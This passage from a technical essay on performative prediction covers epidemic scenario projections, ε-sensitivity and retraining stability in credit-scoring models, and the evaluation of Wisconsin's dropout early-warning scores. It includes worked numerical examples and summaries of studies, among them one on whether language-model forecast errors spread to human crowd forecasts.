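The term p(1 − p) measures how hard the event is to predict, and the client penalizes the forecaster only for (p − f)². The honest forecast then receives no penalty, while publishing 0.40 for restaurants receives a penalty of 0.0225. The pair 0.20 and 0.25 also receives no penalty, because its number for restaurants is right. Misleading officials in this way now gains the forecaster nothing, but the forecaster has a reason to avoid it only if every policy has some chance of occurring.

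Since the client does not know p, it has to estimate the charge from several independent outcomes under the same forecast. Boeken and colleagues give an estimate that is right on average even in small samples, but it needs at least two outcomes for each policy. The method does not require officials to choose the best policy, and it does not require forecast-invariance as long as an observationally correct forecast exists. Independent outcomes are hard to get in an epidemic, however, because although many regions might receive the same forecast, neighboring regions infect each other.

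### Short horizons weaken the path

Many COVID-19 forecasters kept the unconditional target and shortened the horizon. Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues (2021), in *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, collected thirteen teams' forecasts of weekly cases and deaths between October and December 2020. The teams forecast up to four weeks ahead, but the evaluation focused on the first two weeks, when changes in public health measures should have less effect. Officials need time to agree on a measure, and people infected before it starts still appear in later case counts.

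A short horizon weakens the path but leaves the target reflexive in principle, because a forecast published today could still persuade someone to stay at home tomorrow. A two-week horizon weakens the path more for deaths than for reported cases, because deaths lag further behind infections. In the study, several models predicted deaths better than a baseline that repeated the previous week's number, up to three or four weeks ahead. For cases, almost none did clearly better than the baseline beyond one or two weeks. German deaths also rose steadily during the study, which made them easier to predict, so reflexivity need not explain this difference.

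In early November, many models predicted that German cases would keep growing, but cases leveled off. This resembles the stylized case, but it is not evidence that the forecasts prevented an outbreak. Bracher and colleagues think a partial lockdown and new testing rules were probably responsible. German authorities based their measures mainly on infections reported over the previous seven days, so rising cases could have led to both the alarming forecasts and the lockdown.

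*Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (2026) tests four-week forecasts for autumn 2020 that hold policy at its level in the week of the forecast. They are in effect forecasts of what happens if policy stays the same, a condition that is easy to overlook. The test period includes a national lockdown, so an error in such a forecast may only mean that policy changed.

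### Scenarios change the target

*Scenario design for infectious disease projections* (Runge, Shea and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes forecasts of what will happen from scenario projections of what would happen under certain conditions. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, a collaboration of modeling teams, released 14 rounds of such projections between February 2021 and November 2022. Each round had four scenarios, which might combine high or low vaccination with strict or loose distancing.

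Two rounds of these projections directly informed the decision to recommend updated boosters for a wide range of ages from September 2022, according to Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023) in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*. That decision could have made an unconditional forecast of hospital admissions wrong, but not a projection of admissions given a particular level of booster coverage.

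Whether conditioning removes the path depends on exactly what the scenario specifies. Runge and colleagues note that vaccine coverage depends on both public health campaigns and people's own choices. A scenario that fixes coverage accounts for both. If it specifies only what the government recommends, the projection can still affect the outcome through people who get vaccinated because they read it.

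The projections were hard to check. Howerton and colleagues assessed each week of each scenario separately and judged only 31 percent of these scenario-weeks close enough to reality to use in testing the models. For three rounds, they had no data to assess the distancing assumptions. Scenarios stayed close to reality for an average of 22 weeks before unexpected variants invalidated them. The first round also included a scenario without any vaccination as a useful comparison, although regulators had already approved a vaccine and nobody expected the scenario to happen.

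A model's success under the conditions that occurred is limited evidence of how well it would do under others. *Toward World Models for Epidemiology* (2026) argues that a model can make accurate short-term forecasts from wrong structural assumptions, and that those assumptions matter when the model is used to predict the effects of a new intervention. In 18 of the hub's 42 comparisons, the projections based on the most realistic assumptions were not the most accurate, which suggests that some projections were right for the wrong reasons.

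Climate projections also change the target. They give the temperature for particular paths of greenhouse gas emissions, usually without estimating how likely each path is. If a projection leads governments to cut emissions, the temperature changes, but the projection for high emissions may still be correct. In the scenarios published in April 2026, the highest leads to 3.3°C of warming by 2100, compared with 4.6°C before, because the coal growth and expensive renewables assumed in the old scenarios did not happen, according to bne IntelliNews' *Climate modellers cut the worst case for the first time* (2026). IAMC's *Scenarios for CMIP7*, an explainer from a consortium of climate-policy modelers, adds that warming could still exceed 4°C because of uncertainty about the climate system. The figure is lower because the new scenario assumes lower emissions, which does not show that the old projections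 were wrong about the warming that higher emissions would have caused. Earlier projections may have helped prevent those emissions by encouraging climate policy.

A reader may still want to know what will actually happen. Runge and colleagues explain that forecasters can turn scenarios back into an unconditional forecast by giving each one a probability. Suppose the chance of many cases is 0.9 without a distancing order and 0.2 with one, and the forecaster considers an order as likely as not. The combined forecast is

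0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55.

If officials read the combined forecast and issue the order, the chance of many cases is 0.2. Both conditional forecasts are still correct, but the combined forecast is wrong because publishing it changed the probability of an order.

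## Credit scoring: a number for how far the data move

An epidemic forecast gives one number for a whole region, while a bank's credit model makes a separate forecast for every applicant. Applicants who know how the model works may change what they put on the form. In 2020, Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt published a theory of such models, called performative prediction, and illustrated it with a simulation of lending. In this theory, the bank intervenes by choosing a whole model instead of a single number. The model is described by a list of parameters, θ, such as the weight given to each item on the application form.

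### Applicants who adjust to the model

The simulation starts from real credit records that Kaggle, a data-science site, released in 2011. *Microfoundation Inference for Strategic Prediction* (2024) also uses these records. In them, a default means falling at least 90 days behind on payments. The model multiplies each of an applicant's features, such as the number of open credit lines, by a weight and adds the results to get a default score.

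Applicants know the weights, want a low score and can change some of their features at a cost. For a single feature, suppose that moving it from x to x′ costs (x′ − x)²/(2ε), so small changes are cheap and large ones expensive. The applicant chooses the x′ that maximizes

−θx′ − (x′ − x)² / (2ε),

which is x′ = x − εθ. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, give this rule as a standard example of a smooth response to a model. The number ε measures how easily applicants can change. If ε is 5 and the model gives credit lines a weight of 0.4, an applicant with eight lines closes two of them.

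The simulation then pairs the new features with the applicant's original default label. A different model would change the features applicants report but not who defaults. In this graph, default is therefore isolated from the model, and the number of credit lines is reflexive.

This is an assumption of the simulation, not a finding about lending. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) opens with a lending example of the opposite case, in which a high predicted risk leads to a high interest rate, which causes the default. The simulation leaves that path out.

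Even with fixed labels, the relationship between features and default can change. Suppose 30 of 100 applicants with eight credit lines will default, and 10 of 100 applicants with six. Everyone closes two lines. There are still 40 defaults, but the default rate among applicants with six lines has risen from 10 to 30 percent. The graph shows why:

deployed model → reported features ← applicant's finances → default.

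A credit model always predicts default from the reported features. These features are a collider, so default and the model become dependent once the features are known. The bank's old model is now wrong about applicants with six lines, so the bank has a reason to retrain it.

### The distribution map and epsilon-sensitivity

The distribution map, D(θ), gives the joint distribution of features and outcomes that results from deploying the model θ. It takes the place of P(Y | do(F)), but the intervention sets a model instead of F, and the result covers the features as well as the outcome. In the basic theory, the map doesn't depend on earlier deployments, so deploying the same model again always produces the same distribution.

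The theory measures how far apart two distributions are with the Wasserstein-1 distance, W1, also known as the earth mover's distance. If each distribution is a heap of sand, W1 is the smallest average distance the sand has to move to turn one heap into the other. When every applicant closes two credit lines, the distribution moves a distance of 2.

A distribution map is ε-sensitive if

W1(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε × ‖θ − θ′‖ for every pair of models θ and θ′,

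where ‖θ − θ′‖ is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two lists of parameters. In the simulation, a model with a weight of 0.4 on credit lines moves applicants by two lines compared with a model that ignores them, and 2 = 5 × 0.4. If ε is zero, every model produces the same data, as ordinary machine learning assumes.

### When retraining settles down

Suppose the bank repeatedly deploys a model, collects the data that follow, and fits the next model to them. A model is performatively stable if this refitting returns the same model. Stability resembles a fixed point but is a weaker condition, because a stable model can make many errors as long as no other model would fit the data it produces any better.

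The main theorem of 2020 gives conditions under which retraining reaches a stable model. It concerns the loss, a measure of the model's error on one case, and the gradient, the slope of the loss as the parameters change. There are three assumptions:

- The loss is γ-strongly convex, so the gradient changes by at least γ for each unit of distance between two models.
- The loss is β-smooth in the data, so moving a case by one unit changes its gradient by at most β.
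- The distribution map is ε-sensitive, with ε below γ/β.

Retraining then converges to a single stable model, and each round divides the remaining distance to that model by at least γ/(εβ).

The proof compares two deployed models, θ and φ. Let G(θ) and G(φ) be the models the bank gets by retraining on the data from each. On the data from φ, the average gradient at G(φ) is zero, because no nearby model does better there. The data from θ are at most ε‖θ − φ‖ away, so on them the average gradient at G(φ) is at most εβ‖θ − φ‖. Strong convexity also makes this gradient at least γ times the distance from G(φ) to the best model for those data, G(θ). Therefore

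γ‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ εβ‖θ − φ‖.

If εβ/γ is below 1, each round brings any two models closer together, so the procedure has exactly one fixed point.

As an example with one parameter, suppose a bank forecasts its customers' average card balance, in hundreds of dollars, and sets credit limits by the forecast. Higher limits lead to larger balances, so a forecast of θ produces balances with a mean of 10 + 0.5θ. With squared loss, (balance − θ)², the best forecast for any set of balances is their mean. If the bank starts with a forecast of 0, retraining gives

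10, 15, 17.5, 18.75, 19.375, …

and approaches 20, which is stable because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. Here ε is 0.5 and both γ and β are 2, so the theorem requires ε to be below 1 and correctly predicts that the remaining distance halves every round. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) has the same requirement in simulations where the data have a mean of εθ.

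If balances did not respond to the forecast, ε would be zero, the first retraining would give 10, and the second would change nothing. If the mean were 10 + θ, the forecasts would rise without limit (10, 20, 30, ...), and no stable forecast would exist. If the mean were 10 − θ, the forecasts would alternate forever, as in the wheat market.

In the lending simulation, retraining settled within a few rounds when ε was small and failed to settle when ε was very large. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that retraining can fail if any one of the three assumptions is dropped. But the conditions are sufficient, not necessary, so a bank's models may still settle when its ε is above the limit.

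### What epsilon leaves out

Epsilon has no sign, so it doesn't show whether higher forecasts raise or lower balances. If the mean card balance were 10 − 0.5θ, ε would again be 0.5, although higher forecasts would now lower balances. Retraining would give 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25 and so on, converging to about 6.67 from alternating sides. The outcome sensitivity is 0.5 in the first case and −0.5 in the second, and anyone who wants to know how the forecast affects customers needs that sign.

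ε is also a worst-case bound. If a bank alters the weight on credit lines, every applicant's data change, but altering the weight on age by the same amount leaves the data as they were, because applicants cannot change their age. A single ε has to cover both changes, so the larger response determines it. A large ε therefore does not mean that a particular change to the model will have a large effect on the data.

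The value of ε also depends on the units. Suppose adding 0.1 to the weight on income, measured in thousands of dollars, leads applicants to change their reported income by $2,000. Then ε is 2/0.1 = 20. If the bank measures income in dollars, the same change in weight is 0.0001 and the response is 2,000, so ε is 20 million. A value of ε therefore means little unless it is compared with γ and β in the same units. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) simulates lending with a seemingly large ε of 50, but its rule changes an applicant's credit score by at most 25.

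Sometimes no finite ε exists. In the stylized epidemic, a forecast just below one half leads to an outbreak and a forecast just above it does not. The outcomes differ by 1 however close the two forecasts are, so no finite multiple of the difference between forecasts can bound the difference between outcomes. With repeated retraining, the forecast alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

Farina and Perdomo point out that such jumps are common when people act on whether a prediction crosses a threshold. But a sharp threshold for individuals need not cause a jump in the population. If default scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and the bank moves its cutoff from 50 to 51, only 1 percent of applicants get a different decision. The population jumps only if many applicants' decisions change at once, for instance because they all have the same score.

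The response in the 2020 simulation is smooth partly because applicants try to lower their score however low it already is. Applicants who cared only about getting the loan would change nothing if they were already below the cutoff or too far above it, and would otherwise do just enough to get below it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that this standard model of rational applicants produces sharp jumps that often do not match real behavior.

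### A separate bound for each target

Epsilon covers features and outcomes together, but a bank can apply the same definition to one variable at a time. Take the cheapest way of turning the joint distribution D(θ) into D(θ′). Each case moves some distance in features and outcome combined, and its outcome alone moves no further than that. The same plan turns the old distribution of outcomes into the new one, so

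W1 for the outcome alone ≤ W1 for features and outcome ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖.

The outcome's own bound, ε_Y, is therefore never larger than the joint bound and may be much smaller. In the lending simulation, ε is 5 if applicants can change only the credit lines from the earlier example, while ε_Y for default is 0. The retraining theorem uses the joint bound because the best weights depend on both features and outcomes, so a bank may have to keep retraining its model even though its target is isolated.

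Valdrighi and colleagues define another constant that measures how much the model changes the probability of repayment among applicants with the same features. Either this constant or ε_Y can be zero when the other is not. In their simulation, deploying a model raises the credit scores of people who are likely to repay and lowers the scores of others. Repayment then depends on the new score, so the model changes how many people repay but not the repayment rate at any given score.

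In Mendler-Dünner and colleagues' graph, the prediction affects only the outcome, as when a bank charges a higher interest rate. The table shows what changing the model can affect in each case.

| | Applicants only look safer | Applicants' real credit scores change | The interest rate affects repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | Change | Change | Stay the same |
| Overall default rate | Stays the same | Changes | Changes |
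| Default rate among applicants with the same features | Changes | Stays the same | Changes |

All three columns describe a bank forecasting loan default. Whether default is isolated depends on which arrows the graph contains, so a modeler who leaves out the interest rate assumes the answer.

### Learning and steering

A forecaster whose model affects the data can reduce its errors in two ways. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate them by comparing a new model θ with the model φ that produced the current data. Write Risk(θ, D) for the average loss of θ on the distribution D. Then

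Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The left side is the loss after the bank deploys θ. Learning reduces Risk(θ, D(φ)), the loss on current data, while steering reduces the difference in brackets by moving the data to where the model predicts well.

In the card example, suppose that balances always have a variance of 4 and that the bank has deployed a forecast of 10, so the mean balance is 15. The expected squared error of a forecast is the variance plus the squared difference between the forecast and the mean.

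| New forecast | Loss on current data | Change when the data respond | Loss after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4 | +6.25 | 10.25 |
| 20 | 29 | −25 | 4 |

Learning alone gives 15, the best forecast for the current data. But deploying it raises the mean balance to 17.5, so the forecast is out of date again. A forecast of 20 fits the current data very badly, but it is right on average once deployed because it raises the mean balance to 20.

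Retraining would have reached 20 eventually, so here steering only saves time. In other cases, the model with the lowest loss after deployment is not stable. Suppose higher credit limits also make balances vary more, so that their variance equals the forecast instead of 4. The stable forecast is still 20, with a loss of 20. If the bank publishes 18, the mean balance is 19 and the loss is 18 + 1² = 19. This forecast is wrong by $100 on average, but its loss is lower because lower limits make balances vary less. Retraining would move the forecast back towards 20.

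This calculation does not account for whether lower limits make customers better off. How much a company can gain by steering depends on its influence over people, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner measure by the largest average change the company can cause in those people's data. A company with no such influence can only learn from current conditions. In one economic model they describe, competition between two companies offering identical services is enough to eliminate this influence.

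### Measuring change in predictions

Two neural networks with very different parameters can make identical predictions. Applicants would respond to both in the same way, so distance between parameters is a poor measure of how much the bank has changed its model. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, measure the distance between predictions instead. Their condition is

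χ²(D(f′), D(f)) ≤ ε × the average of (f(x) − f′(x))²,

where f and f′ are the two models' prediction functions and the average runs over the population before any model affected it. The χ² divergence squares the change in each case's probability, divides it by the original probability and adds up the results.

With this condition, retraining can converge even if the loss is not convex in the parameters, as is usual for neural networks. Strong convexity in the predictions, which squared loss has, is enough when a few further conditions hold. Keeping W1 and changing only how models are measured would not work. In a counterexample by Mofakhami and colleagues, each retrained value is 3.75 divided by the previous one, so 1.5 leads to 2.5 and then back to 1.5, however small ε is.

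The χ² condition is stricter about how people may respond. The divergence is infinite if any case becomes possible that was impossible before. In the example with 200 applicants, the condition would be violated if each applicant closed two credit lines, because that would produce applicants with four lines, and nobody had four before.

Mofakhami and colleagues therefore used a different response in their own lending simulation, which is based on the code and data from 2020. The simulation swaps an applicant's changeable features for those of another random applicant with probability f(x) + δ, where f(x) is the model's prediction and ranges from 0 to 1 − δ. The default label stays the same. When δ is 0.9, the chance of a swap is between 90 and 100 percent whatever the model predicts, so the choice of model makes little difference, whereas it matters a lot when δ is 0.1. Their theorem guarantees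 that a sufficiently flexible neural network gets close to a stable model if δ is above about 0.67. A small network settled when δ was 0.7 or 0.9.

This is closer to how people respond to a bank, but applicants often see only whether they got the loan. Mofakhami and colleagues suggest measuring sensitivity to decisions as a next step, and Valdrighi and colleagues note that few researchers have studied it yet.

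### Changes to the assumptions in 2025 and 2026

Several recent papers also bound the response but measure it differently. *Nonlinear Performative Prediction* (2025) replaces the distance between distributions with a difference in prediction errors, which a bank can compute from its data whatever their distribution. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) uses total variation, the largest change in the probability of any event, which the threshold for practical isolation also uses. Total variation can differ greatly from W1. If every applicant's income rises by one dollar, W1 is one dollar, but total variation is 1, its maximum, if nobody's new income equals anyone's old one. The 2026 paper studies prediction ranges that should contain the true value a chosen share of the time, and proves that no method can guarantee this once the sensitivity bound reaches 1.

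Wang, Wang and Johansson (2026), in *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation*, keep ε-sensitivity but drop the assumption that the bank sees the whole distribution. Their method trains each model on a worst-case version of a limited sample and still converges under conditions similar to those of the 2020 result. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) reports related stability results for retraining language models.

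Farina and Perdomo drop the bound on the response altogether. They also allow the forecaster to choose at random among several models, much as Perdomo's calibrated forecasts did in the election example. In the stylized epidemic, a forecaster who starts at 0 and retrains on the average of all past outcomes, instead of only the latest, publishes

0, 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.57, …

The outbreak happens every other time, and the forecasts approach one half. Choosing at random from a long list of these forecasts is almost stable, because no single forecast would have fit the resulting outcomes much better.

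They prove this for every no-regret algorithm, meaning one whose average loss over many rounds is almost as low as that of the best single model in hindsight. The result holds however features and outcomes respond, even if they jump. Like Perdomo's calibrated forecasts, the resulting forecasts can still be almost useless. In the epidemic example, their average squared error stays near 0.25.

Randomizing also avoids a computational problem. With one parameter, as in the card example, the stable value is easy to solve for even when retraining fails to find it. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that with many parameters, finding a single stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, even when εβ/γ is only slightly above 1. Probably no efficient method exists for either problem.

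Valdrighi and colleagues drop the assumption that the bank learns every outcome. A bank sees whether people repay only if it lends to them, and this missing data can mislead the bank even when ε is zero. In their example, all applicants would repay, and 90 percent of them have a low value on some feature. The correct model gives the feature no weight. But a bank that starts by favoring high values lends only to the other 10 percent, sees them all repay, and raises the weight to the maximum it allows when it retrains. It then keeps that weight, because it never sees a rejected applicant repay.

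Their remedy is to assume the worst about rejected applicants, within limits set by how similar accepted applicants behaved. In the simulation, it came closer than the other methods they tested to the stable model of a bank that sees every outcome. But the limits depend on how quickly repayment rates change with the features and with the model, which a bank with a fixed cutoff cannot learn from accepted applicants alone. In one experiment, they estimated how repayment varies with the features by having the bank accept a small number of applicants at random.

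## School dropout scores: measuring whether the forecast matters

In the lending simulation, researchers chose how strongly applicants responded to the model. When a forecast is in real use, someone has to estimate that response, and even a very large set of records may not be enough to do so. Wisconsin's dropout forecasts are a good example, because the state wanted them to change the outcomes they predicted.

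From 2012, Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System gave each middle-school student a score from 0 to 1, the estimated probability of graduating from high school on time. It used more than 40 features, including attendance, test scores and family income. Students got a high-risk label if their score plus a margin of error, usually about 0.03, was below 0.785. They got a low-risk label if their score minus the margin was above 0.785, and a moderate-risk label otherwise. School staff could see the results on a website, and counselors used them mainly to decide which incoming ninth-graders to help first. The intended path was

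score → risk label → staff attention → support → graduation.

The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction withdrew the scores in October 2023 while it looked into other tools.

Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, studied about 215,000 eighth-graders. Nearly 97 percent of students labeled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83 percent of those labeled moderate-risk and fewer than 70 percent of those labeled high-risk. These differences suggest that the labels predicted graduation well, but they aren't evidence that the labels affected it. Labels that worked as intended would have narrowed the gap by getting help to high-risk students.

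The scores were also too pessimistic. For example, roughly 80 percent of white students with a score of about 0.35 graduated. A badly calibrated model would produce this pattern even if the warnings had no effect.

### The effect of a high-risk label

Students just below the cutoff for the high-risk label are almost identical to students just above it, but they get a different label. Perdomo and colleagues therefore estimated the label's effect with regression discontinuity, a method that fits a line to the graduation rates on each side of the cutoff and measures the gap between the two lines at the cutoff. The main comparison covered 1,888 students within 0.01 of the cutoff, all in districts whose staff logged on at least once a year.

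The method assumes that nothing else relevant changes abruptly at the cutoff. Scores did not bunch on either side, and students on both sides had similar attendance and backgrounds.

| Change of label | Distance from cutoff | Students | Effect on graduation (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | 0.01 | 1,888 | +4.8 | −2.0 to 11.6 |
| Moderate to high risk | 0.005 | 952 | +5.7 | −4 to 15.5 |
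| Moderate to high risk | 0.02 | 3,461 | +2.4 | −2.5 to 7.3 |
| Low to moderate risk | 0.01 | 2,746 | +2.2 | −2.7 to 7.1 |

An effect of 4.8 points would be large, about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. It would mean that a more pessimistic forecast makes graduation more likely, so the outcome sensitivity would be negative. But the data are also compatible with no effect. If the true effect were 4.8 points, a study this imprecise would reach statistical significance only about 28 percent of the time.

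The estimate covers only the label. A counselor who reads the scores might treat students at 0.75 and 0.76 alike, so the scores could matter even if the labels did not. The estimate could also exaggerate the statewide benefit. If a counselor has time for only 20 students, labeling one more student high-risk may take help away from another.

It also does not show what schools would do without the system. Perdomo and colleagues trained one model on school and district information alone and another that also used individual records. Of the 11 percent of students each model ranked most at risk, 68 percent of the first model's group graduated, compared with 61 percent of the second's. They argue that the same help would have done about as much good for either group, so a much simpler forecast could have replaced the individual scores.

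### Between the label and graduation

Clune and Knowles (2016), in *Delivery of State-provided Predictive Analytics to Schools*, describe how the scores were supposed to work. Schools would receive the data, staff would analyze them, students would get help, and attendance, behavior and grades would improve before graduation rates did. They cite an unpublished study of middle-school principals that found the link between the scores and the help students received was weaker than it could have been.

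The Wisconsin evaluation's only more direct measure of whether schools used the scores is how often districts logged on. About two-thirds did so at least once a year between 2018 and 2021. Their staff could therefore have seen the labels, but log-ins don't show whether a high-risk label brought a student more attention. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the state gave schools no prescriptive guidance on acting on the scores and did not systematically collect data on the help that followed. We therefore can't tell from the records which link between label and outcome was weak.

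The label may also have harmed students by discouraging them or lowering expectations. In The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023), Kennise Perry, who had attended Milwaukee schools, objected that listing children as high risk labels them without giving them a chance. A small overall effect could therefore result from a larger benefit and a larger harm partly cancelling out.

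*Getting students on track for graduation* (Faria, Sorensen and colleagues, 2017) reports a randomized trial of another early-warning system. The trial assigned 37 high schools to adopt the system and 36 to wait a year, and it measured outcomes that come before graduation. In schools with the system, 10 percent of students were chronically absent, compared with 14 percent in the others, and 21 percent failed a course, compared with 26 percent. But the share with too few credits to graduate on time was 14 percent in both groups. Schools with the system did not review data more often or offer more interventions, so it is unclear how the system reduced absences. The trial compared having the whole system with not having it, and one year was too short to measure graduation.

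### Two explanations for the same records

The cutoff helps separate the label's effect from the effects of students' features, because the label changes abruptly there while the features barely change. The score's effect is hard to separate because the score is a fixed function of the features and has no such jump.

Suppose the state publishes each student's risk of dropping out, R, in percent, and calculates it as twice the number of days the student was absent, D. The records show:

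| Days absent (D) | Published risk (R) | Actual dropout rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 20% | 20% |
| 20 | 40% | 40% |

Two models fit these records perfectly:

Model A: dropout rate = 2D
Model B: dropout rate = 3D − 0.5R.

In model A, the forecast has no effect. In model B, absences do more harm, but each additional point of published risk prompts enough help to lower the dropout rate by half a point. Since R = 2D, model B gives a dropout rate of 3D − 0.5R = 2D, the same as model A. The outcome sensitivity is 0 in model A and −0.5 in model B, and more records of this kind could not show which model is right.

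If the state instead published a risk of 40 percent for students with 10 absences, their dropout rate would stay at 20 percent under model A but fall to 10 percent under model B.

### Three ways to separate the effects

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three conditions under which records can reveal the effect of a prediction. All three require the records to include the predictions. They also assume that predictions don't change people's features, and that one person's prediction doesn't affect another person's outcome. The second assumption would fail if a counselor had limited time, because helping one student would leave less time for others.

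**Randomness in the predictions.** Suppose the state tosses a coin for each student to decide whether to raise or lower the published risk by 4 points. Among students with 10 absences, model A predicts a dropout rate of 20 percent either way. Model B predicts 18 percent for those with a published risk of 24 percent, and 22 percent for those with 16 percent. The random adjustment must be unrelated to anything else that affects graduation. It shows only the effects of predictions that a student could have received, so this coin toss would not show the effect of a published risk of 80 percent. Some students would also get less help because of a coin toss, which may be hard to justify.

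The records can show whether the forecast matters if the prediction model is more complex than the direct effect of the features. Suppose the state instead publishes R = D + 0.1D². Students with 10 absences still get 20 percent, but those with 20 absences now get 60 percent. Model A predicts that 40 percent of the students with 20 absences will drop out, and model B predicts 30 percent. The records can now distinguish the models, but only if the direct effect of absences is linear. A curved direct effect of 2.5D − 0.05D² would produce the same dropout rates as model B even if the forecast had no effect. The general result also assumes that the prediction's effect is proportional to the prediction and adds to the effect of the features.

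When a prediction takes only a few values, the label changes abruptly at a cutoff. If the direct effect of the features is smooth, a jump in outcomes at that cutoff must come from the label. The Wisconsin comparison uses this idea. Applying the result to students far from the cutoff also requires assuming that the label has the same effect whatever a student's features are.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested these conditions on census income data, to which they added simulated effects of predictions. They trained a second model on 200,000 records to predict outcomes from both the features and the original predictions, then tested it on outcomes under a different set of predictions. When the original predictions were a fixed linear function of the features, the second model wrongly attributed everything to the predictions and did worse than a model that ignored them. Adding random noise,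 using a more complex prediction model and rounding the predictions each made the second model about as accurate as one trained on outcomes under the new predictions.

The method worked with only a little noise and a moderate amount of data. But with 5,000 records, errors grew as the new predictions moved further from the old ones. Because the researchers built the required conditions into the simulation, these results show that the method works when the conditions hold, but not whether they hold in schools.

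Perdomo and colleagues tried the method in Wisconsin. The state retrained its models every year, so similar students in different years could get somewhat different scores. The researchers treated this variation as a possible source of randomness. Adding the scores and labels to the other features did not improve predictions of graduation, and the average squared error was 0.052 with or without them. The researchers caution that the scores may not have varied randomly enough for the test to work.

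The test would probably have missed a modest effect anyway. Even if a coin toss had decided every student's label and the label changed the chance of graduation by 5 percentage points, knowing the label would have reduced the squared error by only about 0.0006, which is less than the uncertainty of about 0.002 in each reported error.

### Testing a path link by link

Effects on targets near the forecast are often larger and easier to detect. Suppose a high-risk label raises the chance that a student meets a counselor from 20 to 50 percent, a meeting raises the chance of tutoring by 50 points, and tutoring raises the chance of graduation by 10 points. If the label works only through this chain and each step has the same effect on everyone, its effect on graduation is

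0.30 × 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.015, or 1.5 points.

Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose assigning two predictions at random, before anyone deploys a model, and comparing the outcomes. If the outcome has probability a under one prediction and b under the other, the number of people needed in each group is about

N = 3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²].

In the example, detecting the effect on meetings takes about 20 students per group, while detecting an increase in the graduation rate from 80 to 81.5 percent takes about 5,300. Even with 5,300 students per group, the test would detect the increase only about half the time, because the formula gives the group size at which the expected result just reaches significance.

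Measuring each link also shows where a path breaks. Even if the first link is strong, the path has no effect on graduation if tutoring does nothing.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, divides a different path into parts. The question is whether errors in AI forecasts pass into human ones:

AI forecasts → individual people's forecasts → crowd forecast.

The target here is itself a forecast, the combined prediction of users on the forecasting site Metaculus. Spiro reasons that AI could make people's errors more alike if language models make systematic errors, different models share those errors, and people adopt them.

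The first study tested whether models share errors. In 2025, Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions whose answers were already known. All three overestimated the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77 and stayed about the same after Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

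This correlation is weaker evidence of shared biases than it seems, because both forecasters' errors are calculated by subtracting the same outcome. If half of all events happen, and two forecasters independently publish random numbers with a mean of 50 percent and a standard deviation of 10 points, their errors have a correlation of 0.96.

The second study tested whether people adopted the models' errors, using 179 questions that were open before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Spiro compared the last crowd forecast before November 1 with the first one after February 1, 2023. Crowd forecasts tended to move towards the AI forecasts (a correlation of 0.20), but new information could also explain this by moving the crowd towards the truth, which the AI forecasts tended to be near.

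After accounting for movement towards the truth, the estimated effect was 0.023, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.027 to 0.073. By that estimate, when the AI forecast was 10 points above the crowd's, the crowd moved up by an extra 0.23 points. The study had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of that size. Spiro suggests that about 500 questions would be enough, but given the reported uncertainty, a reliable test would need about 1,300.

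The study did not record who had consulted a language model. Nobody could have read these AI forecasts in early 2023, because Spiro produced them two years later as a stand-in for what ChatGPT might have told people.

The third study compared errors by subject. Before ChatGPT, people and models tended to overestimate the same subjects, with a correlation of 0.87 across five categories. ChatGPT cannot have caused that resemblance. Spiro attributes it to a common cause, the public writing that had shaped people's views and that the models learned from. After ChatGPT, the correlation was −0.28, but it is based on only 60 questions, and the change could easily be due to chance.

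### What a null result allows one to conclude

A null result can show that an effect is small if its confidence interval is narrow enough. Spiro's interval suggests that, shortly after ChatGPT's launch, a 10-point difference between the AI and crowd forecasts moved the crowd's forecast towards the AI's by at most about 0.7 points. The Wisconsin interval is too wide for a similar conclusion because it includes an effect of 11.6 points, more than a third of the gap in graduation rates between low-risk and high-risk students.

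Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for effects too small to detect with the number of people available. In any study, some nonzero effects are too small to detect, so a null result cannot show that the effect is exactly zero.

Both results also depend on how people used the forecasts at the time. The same high-risk label might have a larger effect in a school that automatically offered tutoring to every student given that label. The Metaculus crowd was considerably more accurate than the three models Spiro tested, so its members had little reason to follow them. A more accurate model might have more influence.

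Showing that a target is isolated requires knowing the causal graph. In a Wisconsin district where nobody ever saw or heard about the scores, graduation was isolated from them, and no statistical test is needed to know this. Where staff did read the scores, even an average effect of exactly zero would not rule out a causal path from the scores to graduation, because effects on different students can cancel out.

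## Crime forecasts: the event and its record

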